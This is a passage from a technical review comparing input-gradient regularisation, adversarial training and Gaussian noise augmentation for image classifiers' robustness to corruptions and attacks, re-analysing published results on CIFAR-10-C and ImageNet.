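Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained many copies of one small network on CIFAR-10, varying only the training method and its strength. The network had six convolutional layers with ReLUs and a final linear layer. They trained some copies with a penalty on the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm of the input gradient, unsquared, as the first-order formula requires. They trained others on an equal mix of clean images and one-step attacks, or on seven-step PGD attacks. They then tested the networks with a PGD attack with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255. On a CIFAR-10 image, this allows an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.28, nearly three times the ℓ2 radius of 0.1 that works best against corruptions.

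They plotted three quantities against training strength: the average gradient norm, the share of pictures whose predicted class the attack could change, and clean accuracy. For all three, the curve for each penalty almost matched the curve for the corresponding attack (the ℓ1 penalty with ℓ∞ attacks, and the ℓ2 penalty with ℓ2 attacks). After they rescaled the radii for the number of pixels, the ℓ1 and ℓ2 curves nearly coincided as well. The curves for PGD training were also very similar, although PGD does not rely on a single linear approximation. The penalties and adversarial training all gave about the same trade-off between clean accuracy and vulnerability.

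The choice of norm mattered little because the two gradient norms were almost exactly proportional across the trained networks, so lowering one lowered the other. The test attack also mattered little. One-step attacks, iterative attacks and DeepFool (which looks for the nearest decision boundary) gave quite different levels of vulnerability, but vulnerability rose almost linearly with the average gradient norm under each of them.

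One gradient-based penalty, the cross-Lipschitz regulariser, did not fit the pattern, and at high strengths its trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was much worse. It penalises the squared difference between the gradients of every pair of logits and weights all pairs equally. The small-noise penalty for Gaussian augmentation is also a sum of squared differences between logit gradients, but it weights each pair by the product of the two predicted probabilities. If all classes had equal probabilities, the two penalties would be the same up to a constant factor. How a penalty weights the classes can therefore affect the result, so the good match between adversarial training and its own penalty does not necessarily extend to noise.

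### How accurate the linear formula is

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that adversarial vulnerability is largely a first-order effect. Their curves support a slightly weaker claim, that networks with larger gradient norms are more vulnerable. Vulnerability would still rise steadily with the gradient norm even if the linear formula were wrong by the same factor for every network.

One of their own measurements shows an error of this kind. On CIFAR-10 pictures enlarged to 256 × 256 pixels, they divided the rise in loss under attack by the attack radius to get the average slope between the clean picture and the attacked one. The gradient at the clean picture was only about half as large as this slope, so the linear formula missed about half of the rise in loss. This happened even though the attacks changed each value by at most 0.08% of the pixel range, a fifth of one step on the 256-level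 scale. They suggest that this error may be why training on PGD attacks works better in practice than training on one-step attacks.

In the same experiments, gradient norms fell on the training images during training but rose on the test images, unless the regularisation was very strong. A small penalty at the end of training therefore does not guarantee small gradients on new images. The penalty is applied only to the training images. Adversarial training has the same limitation, so this result does not distinguish the two methods.

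Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, measured the range of the linear approximation directly. They moved pictures by increasing amounts in a fixed direction and compared the actual change in an image encoder's embedding, the list of numbers it produces for a picture, with the linear prediction. They measured the movement in grey levels, where one grey level is a root-mean-square change of 1/255 per colour value. In seven trained ImageNet encoders, the response departed from the prediction by more than 10% after a median change of only 0.05 to 0.31 grey levels in random directions. In the most sensitive direction, it did so below 0.1 grey levels for at least 90% of pictures. An ℓ2 radius of 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 picture is about 0.45 grey levels, so if CIFAR-10 classifiers resemble these encoders, the radius that helps with corruptions is already outside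 the linear range.

The previous test used a strict 10% tolerance and measured changes in an embedding rather than a loss. Their test of ODIN, a method for detecting unfamiliar pictures, is closer to an attack because ODIN takes one step of 0.357 grey levels along the sign of a gradient. The resulting change in the classifier's score had the predicted sign for at least 97.8% of pictures, but its median size was only 31% to 64% of the prediction. Getting the sign right may be enough for one-step adversarial training to find useful perturbations well beyond the range where the formula for the loss is accurate.

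Szymkowiak and colleagues also measured ResNet-50 networks that had undergone adversarial training at ℓ2 radii from 0.03 to 5. The linear range stayed at 0.20 to 0.23 grey levels at every radius, but the mean squared length of the linear prediction for random directions fell by a factor of about 1,700 across those radii. This fits the idea that adversarial training flattens the network at clean pictures. At the largest radius, however, the squared response to a random change peaked at 658 times the linear prediction, when the change was 37 grey levels. Without adversarial training, the peak was 2.6 times the linear prediction. A typical CIFAR-10-C corruption has an ℓ2 distance of 5, or about 23 grey levels, so the gradient at the clean picture may be nearly useless for predicting how a strongly adversarially trained network responds to changes of that size.

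### A transformer on ImageNet

In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba made the comparison on full ImageNet. They started every run from a Swin transformer, an image classifier with smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs, that had already been trained on clean images. They then trained one version with a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the gradient at clean images, and the other on three-step PGD attacks with an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. The table gives their accuracies in per cent under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks.

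| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient regularisation | 77.8 | 72.0 | 66.2 | 51.6 |
| Adversarial training at 4/255 | 77.2 | 72.5 | 67.4 | 56.1 |

The gap grows from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 4.5 points at 4/255, as one would expect of an approximation that gets worse with distance. But the adversarially trained network was trained only at 4/255, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues point out that training at a smaller radius might have widened the gap at 1/255 and 2/255. The comparison at 4/255 is the fairest, since they set the penalty strength with that radius in mind.

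The gradient penalty in this experiment was already stronger than the theory prescribes. For training on perturbed images alone, the first-order formula adds 4/255 times the gradient norm to the loss, with equal weights on the two terms. The experiment used a weight of 0.8 for the loss and 1.2 for the penalty, which made the penalty 1.5 times as strong relative to the loss. Raising this ratio to 2.3 increased robust accuracy only to 52.5% and reduced clean accuracy to about 76%. A weak penalty therefore does not seem to explain the remaining gap.

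Measurements around the clean images suggest a cause. The two robust networks had the same average gradient norm at clean images (0.31 in ℓ2, against 28.7 for the standard network) and nearly the same curvature. But both the gradient and the curvature increased faster between the clean image and the attacked one in the network trained with the penalty. Adversarial training kept the loss flatter farther from the clean images, where a penalty on clean images has no direct effect.

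The loss can also rise steeply a short distance from an image even when the gradient at the image is small. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail even though the network isn't robust, which is called gradient masking. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' checks for this included AutoAttack, which has a search that uses no gradients. They also tested the penalised network against attacks built on the adversarially trained network. Its accuracy was 63.6% under these transferred attacks and 54% under attacks built on the penalised network itself. If its gradients were masked, one would expect the transferred attacks to be more effective.

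The paper's other experiments fit less neatly with the view that only gradient size matters. One network was trained to align the gradient of a class score with the edges in the picture, without any penalty on gradient size. It reached 35.0% robust accuracy at 4/255, well below the other two methods but far above zero. In another experiment, robust accuracy went from 51.7% to 52.0% after ten more epochs (passes through the training set) with the gradient penalty and with Gaussian noise (σ = 4/255) added to the pictures. Neither the paper nor its appendices report tests of any of these networks on corruptions, so it remains open whether the Swin network's gradient penalty would also match adversarial training on corrupted images.

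### Why the activation function matters

Gradient penalties had performed poorly on ImageNet before this work. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspected that the activation function was the cause, so they took a trained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with GELU or SiLU, which have a similar shape but no kink at zero. They briefly retrained each modified network to recover from the swap, and did the same for a version that kept its ReLUs. They then trained each version for 50 epochs with either gradient regularisation or adversarial training. The robust accuracies below are again for AutoAttack at 4/255.

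| Activation | Gradient regularisation, clean | Gradient regularisation, robust | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9 | 6.8 | 59.5 | 31.6 |
| GELU | 60.3 | 30.0 | 59.3 | 32.6 |
| SiLU | 61.8 | 30.6 | 60.6 | 33.4 |

Changing from ReLU to GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with gradient regularisation and by one point with adversarial training. With ReLUs, the gradient penalty also removed most of the network's clean accuracy.

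To reduce the penalty, gradient descent uses the derivative of the input gradient with respect to the weights. A single ReLU unit with output v · max(0, wx + b) has slope vw with respect to x when it is active and zero when it is inactive. Changing the bias b far enough would switch an active unit off and remove the slope, but the derivative of the slope with respect to b is zero on both sides of the kink, so gradient descent cannot anticipate the switch. When a weight update moves a kink past a training image, the input gradient jumps, and so does the penalty. The slope of a GELU unit changes gradually with b, so its derivative does show how changing b affects the slope.

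In a full classifier, the bias also affects the penalty through the predicted probabilities, so it still receives some gradient from the penalty. But a deep network has many units that may switch at each update. Adversarial training avoids this difficulty because it uses only the first derivative of the loss with respect to the weights. The loss is continuous across a kink, and its value at the perturbed image already includes the effect of any kinks between the original image and the perturbed one.

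The optimiser also matters. The gradient norm changes drastically early in training, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that a penalty strong enough to compete with adversarial training could make training crash, even on smooth networks. They needed a low initial learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which scales the step for each weight by the recent size of its derivatives. Plain stochastic gradient descent, long the usual choice for ResNets, does not scale steps this way.

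A weak result for gradient regularisation on a ReLU network may therefore mean either that the theory is wrong at that radius or that the optimiser failed to minimise the penalty. Tuning can hide an optimisation failure. If strong penalties make training fail, a search over λ will select a weak one, and the final network will have normal clean accuracy and only a small gain in robustness. To tell the two explanations apart, one would have to repeat the experiment with a smooth activation function, or check that the gradient norm had fallen as far as it does under adversarial training.

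ReLUs do not always cause this failure, though. The small CIFAR-10 networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had ReLUs, and their gradient penalties matched adversarial training closely. Those networks were much shallower than a ResNet-50 and were tested with an attack about a third as large. Depth and penalty strength both seem likely to matter, but neither experiment varied them separately. At the small radii that help with corruptions, the corresponding penalty is weak, so optimisation problems are less likely to explain a poor result than they are at 4/255.

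### One-step training that collapses

Catastrophic overfitting can happen when adversarial training relies on the linear approximation at too large a radius. FGSM produces training images that all lie at corners of the permitted region. If the loss is nearly linear, lowering it at those corners also lowers it elsewhere in the region, but if the loss is curved, it can be low at the clean image and at the corner and high in between. FGSM training never includes these intermediate points, whereas PGD can find them.

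*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) showed the bend in the loss surface by testing a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, with one-step attacks of different sizes. The network's accuracy dropped sharply against attacks of 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. If the loss were linear along the attack, a smaller attack could not do more damage than a larger one in the same direction. Earlier in training, the loss surface had been close to linear, and the network had similar accuracy against FGSM and PGD.

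The collapse is fast. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* distinguishes it from ordinary robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy declines gradually.

In the cases this 2025 paper describes, robust accuracy falls to almost zero after a certain epoch. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked one such fall by saving an 18-layer network every 100 batches during FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the one-step attack direction and the PGD direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the one-step attack no longer pointed near the damaging direction and the network was in effect training on clean images from then on.

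The loss surface becomes nonlinear before robustness disappears. In finer measurements, Pan found that the cosine declined over 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. Teymourian and colleagues use a similar warning sign, the cosine between the input gradients before and after the attack step, which is 1 on a linear loss surface because the two gradients are identical. In their FGSM run, it began to drop about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

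Researchers still disagree about why the network enters this state. Pan attributes it to the weights drifting in a direction that barely changes the training loss. Moving from an average of recent weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) instead attributes it to the narrow range of directions in one-step attacks, and compares the result to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a particular trigger pattern. Both accounts are compatible with a failure of linearity, which describes the state of the loss surface but not how training reached it.

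Gradient regularisation has no attack step, so it avoids the collapse that can occur in one-step adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that one-step training of a Swin transformer collapsed after epoch 43, even with random starting points, which often prevent the problem. By epoch 57 the network had 52% accuracy under FGSM and 9.8% under 100-step PGD. The network trained with the gradient penalty stayed robust for all 100 epochs. This advantage matters little for corruptions, because a radius of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 distance of 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, about 17 times the radius that works best on CIFAR-10-C.

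### Recent penalties that replace the inner search

Researchers have kept looking for penalties that can replace the inner maximisation and need less computation. Some methods keep a one-step attack and add a penalty. Pan trains on the clean loss plus two penalties on the difference between the logits for clean and attacked pictures. For a small attack, that difference approximates the slope of the logits along the attack direction, so the method resembles a gradient penalty measured over a finite distance. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs still collapsed. Pan therefore added a safeguard that resets the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out pictures drops, and no run collapsed after that. The method reached 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes, it reached 27.2%, which was 0.25 points above multi-step adversarial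 training, with about half the computation.

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, train without an attack or an input gradient. Their method relies on ReLU networks being linear between kinks. For a given image, they write each ReLU layer's effect as a correction along a single direction, computed from values already present in the forward pass. A network with L layers yields at most L − 1 such directions in image space. Training then penalises the network's response along these directions, without a second pass of differentiation.

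To check that these directions matter, Johnson and Rim removed the part of successful attacks that lay along them. The attack success rate fell from 28.0% to 9.2%, but only to 25.4% when they removed the same number of random directions instead. Per epoch, the penalty takes about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps. The networks it produced were as robust as those from 40-step adversarial training for perturbations of up to 1.2% of the picture's ℓ2 length, and matched those from three-step training up to 2%. Adversarial training did better beyond that, which Johnson and Rim attribute to perturbations large enough to switch units and leave the linear region. These results are all for MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, and Johnson and Rim do not claim that the same range would hold for higher-resolution pictures.

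## A controlled comparison of the three methods, corruption by corruption

Testing whether a gradient penalty can replace the other two methods on corrupted images requires networks that differ only in their training. Kireev and colleagues trained such a set. They used one architecture, searched for the best strength of each method, and tested every network on all 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C. They posted their results in March 2021 and published them in August 2022. Their tables are detailed enough to check some of the paper's conclusions.

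### The networks and the search

Every network was a pre-activation ResNet-18, in which normalisation and the ReLU come before each convolution. Kireev and colleagues trained each one on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, with the same optimiser, learning rates and batch size, and with the usual random flips and crops. They tested the network from the last epoch, so no method benefited from a lucky stopping point.

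Each method has one main setting, which was tuned for the highest average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C itself. For ℓ2 adversarial training, the best of eight radii from 0.01 to 1 was 0.1. For Gaussian augmentation, the best of five noise levels from 0.02 to 0.2 was σ = 0.05 when every image was noisy and σ = 0.1 when half of them were. If the best value lay at the end of a range, the range was extended. The strength λ of the gradient penalty was also tuned, but the list of search ranges omits it.

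### Results on CIFAR-10-C

These are the accuracies that Kireev and colleagues report, in per cent and averaged over the five severities.

| Group | Corruption | Standard | Gradient regularisation | Gaussian, 100% | Gaussian, 50% | Adversarial, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 67.6 | 87.8 | 90.8 | 83.4 |
| Noise | Shot noise | 60.1 | 75.1 | 89.2 | 91.2 | 86.4 |
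| Noise | Impulse noise | 51.4 | 66.1 | 76.8 | 87.3 | 75.1 |
| Blur | Defocus blur | 83.8 | 83.9 | 78.8 | 86.5 | 87.1 |
| Blur | Glass blur | 56.6 | 63.5 | 76.0 | 79.3 | 77.2 |
| Blur | Motion blur | 79.1 | 78.9 | 72.0 | 82.2 | 82.3 |
| Blur | Zoom blur | 79.7 | 81.4 | 76.0 | 85.2 | 86.0 |
| Weather | Snow | 82.8 | 82.8 | 86.0 | 85.9 | 86.6 |
| Weather | Frost | 80.6 | 83.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
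| Weather | Fog | 88.5 | 83.1 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 77.5 |
| Weather | Brightness | 93.3 | 91.9 | 91.0 | 91.2 | 92.0 |
| Digital | Contrast | 76.4 | 68.1 | 58.4 | 66.3 | 63.5 |
| Digital | Elastic transform | 84.4 | 84.4 | 80.2 | 86.3 | 86.9 |
| Digital | Pixelation | 76.7 | 79.8 | 87.4 | 87.7 | 89.9 |
| Digital | JPEG | 79.3 | 85.3 | 88.6 | 89.8 | 90.2 |
| | **Average** | **74.6** | **78.3** | **80.5** | **85.0** | **83.4** |

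Gradient regularisation raises the average by 3.7 points, about 42% of the 8.8-point gain from adversarial training. The paper's claim that a gradient penalty cannot explain what the other methods achieve is based on this comparison.

Gradient regularisation lowered accuracy on clean pictures slightly more than adversarial training did. Standard training classified 95.1% of them correctly, adversarial training 93.6% and gradient regularisation 93.4%. On corrupted pictures, gradient regularisation gave less than half the benefit of adversarial training. Its effect on clean accuracy makes it unlikely that λ was too small to matter.

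The order of the other two methods depends on the version of Gaussian augmentation. In the main text, Kireev and colleagues use the 100% version and rank adversarial training first and Gaussian augmentation second, but the 50% version has the highest average in the table. They print both versions' results in grey because the training noise is also one of the test corruptions.

### Noise and everything else

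Leaving out the whole noise group removes this overlap, and Rusak and colleagues did the same for ImageNet-C in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020). The averages below are calculated from the figures in the paper by Kireev and colleagues, which does not include them. They use the groups that Hendrycks and Dietterich defined for the benchmark.

| Group | Standard | Gradient regularisation | Gaussian, 100% | Gaussian, 50% | Adversarial, ℓ2 |
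|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (3) | 52.9 | 69.6 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 81.6 |
| Blur (4) | 74.8 | 76.9 | 75.7 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Weather (4) | 86.3 | 85.2 | 83.9 | 85.8 | 85.8 |
| Digital (4) | 79.2 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| All except noise (12) | 80.1 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 83.9 | 83.8 |

Outside the noise group, gradient regularisation gains only 0.4 points, while adversarial training gains 3.7. Gradient regularisation therefore achieves only 11% of the adversarial training gain on these corruptions, compared with 58% on noise. The three noise corruptions, out of 15 in total, account for about nine-tenths of gradient regularisation's total improvement and about two-thirds of adversarial training's.

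The penalty's net gain is small because its larger gains and losses mostly cancel out. Again leaving out noise, the penalty gains a total of 20.2 points on the corruptions where it helps and loses 15.3 on those where it hurts, while adversarial training gains 70.1 and loses 25.2. The penalty therefore has 29% of adversarial training's gains but 61% of its losses. For example, the penalty gains 6.9 points on glass blur and 3.1 on pixelation, compared with 20.6 and 13.2 for adversarial training, but it loses 8.3 points on low contrast, compared with 12.9.

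When the noise group is excluded, the 100% version of Gaussian augmentation falls below standard training, mainly because of defocus blur, motion blur, fog and contrast. The 50% version ties with adversarial training at just under 84%. Adversarial training is ahead on eight of the 12 remaining corruptions, usually by less than a point, and behind on fog, frost, glass blur and contrast. The noise-trained network needs the clean half of each batch to match adversarial training, because without it the network specialises in one noise level.

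The table supports the claim that adversarial training beats the 100% version of Gaussian augmentation, but not the general claim that worst-case perturbations work better than random ones on corruptions. Gradient regularisation is clearly behind both adversarial training and the 50% version of Gaussian augmentation, with or without the noise group.

### Mild and severe corruptions

The gradient penalty does best on severe corruptions, although one might expect it to do best on mild ones because it acts only at the clean image.

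| Training | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.6 | 82.3 | 76.2 | 69.2 | 57.9 |
| Gradient regularisation | 87.9 | 84.9 | 81.0 | 74.8 | 65.5 |
| Gaussian, 100% | 89.2 | 86.3 | 82.3 | 76.4 | 68.1 |
| Gaussian, 50% | 91.0 | 89.1 | 86.8 | 82.6 | 75.8 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 91.1 | 88.8 | 85.5 | 79.8 | 71.8 |

At severity 1 the penalty gains 0.3 points, less than a tenth of the 3.5 points that adversarial training gains. At severity 5 it gains 7.6 points, more than half of adversarial training's 13.9. The penalty gains so little at severity 1 partly because it lowers clean accuracy by 1.7 points, and mild corruptions leave little lost accuracy to recover. But adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by nearly as much and still improves accuracy on the mildest corruptions.

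Severity 1 is also mild only relative to the higher severities, since its images are already an average ℓ2 distance of about 3.0 from the clean ones, or 30 times the best adversarial radius.

Gradient regularisation averages 78.8% in this severity table but 78.3% in the table by corruption. The paper does not explain the difference, which may come from different training runs or different values of λ. Even if the higher figure is right and the whole difference lies outside the noise group, gradient regularisation's average on the other 12 corruptions would be 81.1% instead of 80.5%, still well short of 83.8%.

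### Does adversarial training help on every group?

Under the benchmark's own grouping, adversarial training lowers average accuracy on the weather group from 86.3% with standard training to about 85.8%. Accuracy rises by 3.8 points on snow and 6.3 on frost, but falls by 11.0 on fog and 1.3 on brightness. This is an exception to Kireev and colleagues' claim that adversarial training, unlike the other methods, "helps for each corruption type", meaning each of the four groups.

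The decline is only half a point, so it would be hard to see in the bar chart accompanying the claim. A different grouping could also explain it. The paper does not list the members of its groups, and neither does the guide that Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022) published with their code.

Moving fog from weather to digital would make the claim true, since adversarial training would then gain 2.9 points on weather and 0.5 on digital. But the paper also states that Gaussian augmentation does worse than standard training on weather, and with fog moved, the 100% version would do 2.5 points better. If brightness were moved instead, adversarial training would still lose 0.3 points on weather, so neither change fits both statements.

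Another possibility is that the chart includes the benchmark's four extra corruptions. *DFM-X* (2023), which tests on all 19, counts spatter as weather. Adversarial training would come out ahead on a weather group that includes spatter if it gained more than 2.2 points on spatter. Kireev and colleagues cite earlier work by Wong and Kolter in which adversarial training improved accuracy on spatter. But they also describe the four extra corruptions as not commonly used and report averages over the other 15.

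Adversarial training, gradient regularisation and both versions of Gaussian augmentation all make the network perform worse on fog, contrast and brightness corruptions. Kireev and colleagues point out the losses on fog and contrast, and Ford and colleagues had already found losses on severe fog and contrast in 2019. All three methods seem to make the network rely less on something it needs for hazy and low-contrast pictures.

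### How the result depends on the radius

Earlier studies had often concluded that adversarial training does not help with corruptions. Kireev and colleagues argue that those studies used networks trained to resist attacks, with radii much too large for corruptions. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 82.7% with an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, but 73.8% with 8/255, the usual choice in work on attacks. The second figure is slightly worse than the accuracy without adversarial training.

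The ℓ2 results follow the same curve once the radii are in the same units. The two ℓ∞ radii correspond to ℓ2 lengths of 0.22 and 1.74. ℓ2 training gives 82.9% at radius 0.2 but only 73.7% at radius 1. The size of the perturbation therefore seems to matter much more than the norm.

Leaving half of each batch clean did not help ℓ∞ adversarial training. Its best result was 82.4%, compared with 82.7% when every image was perturbed. The same change improved the result for Gaussian augmentation by 4.5 points.

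The next table shows ℓ2 adversarial training at all radii. The overall averages are from the paper, and the group averages are again simple arithmetic on its figures. The snow entries for radius 0 and radius 0.01 appear to be swapped in the paper's table. Swapping them back reproduces the printed averages for both radii and matches the snow figure in the table by corruption, so the group averages here use the corrected order.

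| Training | All 15 | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All except noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.6 | 52.9 | 74.8 | 86.3 | 79.2 | 80.1 |
| Radius 0.01 | 78.2 | 63.0 | 77.1 | 87.3 | 81.5 | 82.0 |
| Radius 0.05 | 81.9 | 74.7 | 81.3 | 87.0 | 83.0 | 83.7 |
| Radius 0.08 | 83.1 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 86.4 | 82.8 | 83.9 |
| Radius 0.1 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| Radius 0.15 | 83.3 | 82.7 | 83.8 | 84.5 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
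| Radius 0.2 | 82.9 | 83.4 | 83.9 | 83.2 | 81.2 | 82.8 |
| Radius 0.5 | 79.4 | 82.9 | 82.0 | 77.0 | 76.5 | 78.5 |
| Radius 1 | 73.7 | 77.7 | 77.1 | 69.9 | 71.0 | 72.7 |
| Gradient regularisation | 78.3 | 69.6 | 76.9 | 85.2 | 79.4 | 80.5 |

No single radius is best for every corruption. Robustness to noise and blur improves up to a radius of 0.2, while robustness to weather corruptions peaks at 0.01 and to digital corruptions at 0.05. The best radius varies even more among individual corruptions. Impulse noise does best at 0.5, frost at 0.05 or 0.08, and fog, contrast and brightness with no adversarial training. The overall optimum of 0.1 is a compromise that depends on which corruptions the benchmark contains.

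At a radius of 0.05, adversarial training improves on standard training in all four groups, by 0.7 points on weather and by more on the other three. The paper's claim about corruption groups therefore holds at half the radius the paper recommends.

Adversarial training also needs only a small radius to achieve most of its gain on the 12 corruptions outside the noise group. It achieves half of that gain at radius 0.01 and nearly all of it at 0.05. Between 0.05 and 0.1, the overall average rises mainly because accuracy on noise increases from 74.7% to 81.6%.

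### Is gradient regularisation the same as a very small radius?

Gradient regularisation averages 78.3% and adversarial training at radius 0.01 averages 78.2%. A simple interpretation is that the two methods are equivalent at very small radii, where only the slope of the loss matters, and that adversarial training gains a further five points at larger radii by controlling the loss farther from the clean image.

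This is plausible because a radius of 0.01, about a twentieth of a grey level, is around the bottom of the range in which Szymkowiak and colleagues found that ImageNet encoders depart noticeably from the linear prediction.

The methods' results agree on average but differ on individual corruptions, so the methods are not equivalent. The penalised network is 6.6 points better on noise but 1.5 points worse on the other 12 corruptions, and is particularly weak on contrast (68.1% against 72.3%) and fog (83.1% against 86.7%).

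No other radius of adversarial training matches the penalised network across all the corruptions either. I estimated the radius that would give the penalised network's accuracy on each corruption by interpolating between the radii that Kireev and colleagues tested. It is about 0.03 for Gaussian noise, shot noise, fog and contrast, below 0.01 for pixelation, JPEG compression, frost and zoom blur, and zero for elastic transforms. The penalty therefore has the side effects of adversarial training at one radius but only the benefits of training at a much smaller one.

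Such a mismatch would not necessarily refute the small-perturbation theory. The penalty may have used the squared gradient norm, whereas the theory involves the norm itself. The best-performing λ may also have been too large for a fair comparison with radius 0.01. Differences between training runs could explain gaps of about a point, but are unlikely to explain the 6.6-point gap on noise.

The figure of 11% may understate what a gradient penalty can do on blur, weather and digital corruptions, because the search chose λ for the highest overall average. Suppose that some value of λ matched adversarial training at radius 0.01, with 82.0% outside the noise group and 78.2% overall. The search would still have selected the network in the table, which scores 78.3% overall but only 80.5% outside noise. If the equivalence holds at radius 0.01, the right penalty could reach about half of the adversarial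 gain on those corruptions.

A better test would penalise the unsquared gradient norm with a weight of 0.01, compare that network with one trained adversarially at radius 0.01, and then increase the weight and radius together. If the theory is right, the two networks would perform similarly on every corruption at first and differ more as the radius grew. The published figures compare a single tuned penalty with a range of radii, so they cannot show the radius at which the methods begin to differ. In those figures, the tuned penalty scored five points below adversarial training at its best radius.

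### ImageNet-100

The results differ on larger photographs. Kireev and colleagues trained the same architecture for 100 epochs on ImageNet-100 and tested it on the corresponding classes of ImageNet-C. They did not report results for gradient regularisation in this experiment.

| Training | Clean | Severity 1 | Severity 5 | Average over corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.6 | 70.9 | 25.4 | 47.5 |
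| Gaussian, 100% | 86.4 | 70.1 | 25.3 | 46.7 |
| Gaussian, 50% | 83.8 | 73.8 | 34.8 | 55.2 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 86.5 | 70.6 | 27.4 | 47.7 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.3 | 70.1 | 27.9 | 48.4 |

Adversarial training gains 0.9 points, about a tenth of its gain on CIFAR-10-C. It is slightly worse than standard training at the two mildest severities and better at the three harshest. The best ℓ2 radius was 0.05, half the CIFAR-10 value, and the perturbation is spread over 49 times as many colour values because the images are 224 × 224 pixels. The typical change to each value is therefore about 14 times smaller than on CIFAR-10.

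The 50% version of Gaussian augmentation is far ahead, with a gain of 7.7 points. Its best noise level was σ = 0.5, half the full pixel range, which lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 points. The three noise corruptions must account for some of the gain, but they could account for all of it only if accuracy on each rose by about 38 points. That is more than the 27 to 29 points that Ford and colleagues found for noise training on full ImageNet, so some improvement on other corruptions seems likely.

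The 100% version did worse than standard training at every noise level tried. It did best at the lowest level, σ = 0.001, which is a quarter of one step on the 256-level scale and no larger than the rounding error in an ordinary image file. Kireev and colleagues attribute the 0.8-point loss to overfitting to the noise level, but with noise this weak, chance variation between training runs could also explain it. If runs do vary that much, the 0.9-point gain from adversarial training could also be due to chance.

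They also tested these networks on two datasets without synthetic corruptions. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs selected because they fool classifiers, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures, embroidery and other renditions. ℓ2 adversarial training scored 5.5% on ImageNet-A and 33.2% on ImageNet-R, compared with 5.9% and 33.2% for standard training. Neither version of Gaussian augmentation beat standard training on either dataset. The gains on synthetic corruptions did not carry over, though they had tuned all the networks for ImageNet-C, and other settings might do somewhat better.

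The ImageNet-100 results do not settle the question about gradient penalties. Adversarial training produces only a small gain there for a penalty to explain. The large gain comes from noise with a standard deviation of half the pixel range, which is too large for a small-perturbation formula to have much relevance.

### How much the design limits the conclusions

The most obvious weakness is that tuning used the 15 test corruptions instead of the benchmark's four extra ones, which makes the scores somewhat too high. The radius results give an idea of how much this matters for adversarial training. Choosing the radius on noise alone, or on blur alone, would have given 0.2 and an overall average of 82.9%, half a point below the optimum. Choosing it on digital corruptions alone would have given 0.05 and 81.9%. Both averages are well above the 78.3% of gradient regularisation, which was also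 tuned on the test corruptions. Only choosing the radius on weather alone, which would have given 0.01, would have lost this advantage.

The lack of repeated runs matters more for small differences. The tables give one accuracy for each method and don't show how much it would vary with different random starting weights. The two averages for gradient regularisation, 78.3% and 78.8%, suggest that differences of half a point deserve little weight. Such differences include adversarial training's decline on weather corruptions, the penalty's gain of 0.4 points outside noise, and any ranking of adversarial training against the 50% version on the 12 other corruptions. The gap of more than three points between the penalty and adversarial training on those 12 is much less likely to be chance.

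Gradient regularisation is the least well documented of the methods. Kireev and colleagues cite Drucker and LeCun for it, which suggests a squared ℓ2 penalty, but they do not give the formula, the values of λ they tried or the one they chose. Finlay and Oberman trained CIFAR-10 networks with both squared ℓ2 and squared ℓ1 penalties, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues left the norms unsquared, so the name does not identify the exact penalty. The code's guide gives commands for standard, adversarial and perceptual training (a variant of adversarial training that also perturbs the network's inner layers) but none for the gradient penalty.

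The architecture may also have put the penalty at a disadvantage, because ResNet-18 uses ReLUs, and a strong gradient penalty failed with ReLUs in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. The penalty in the CIFAR-10 experiment was presumably much weaker, since clean accuracy stayed above 93%. Even so, if the optimiser had trouble reducing the penalty, one would expect the network to lose clean accuracy and gain little robustness, as happened here.

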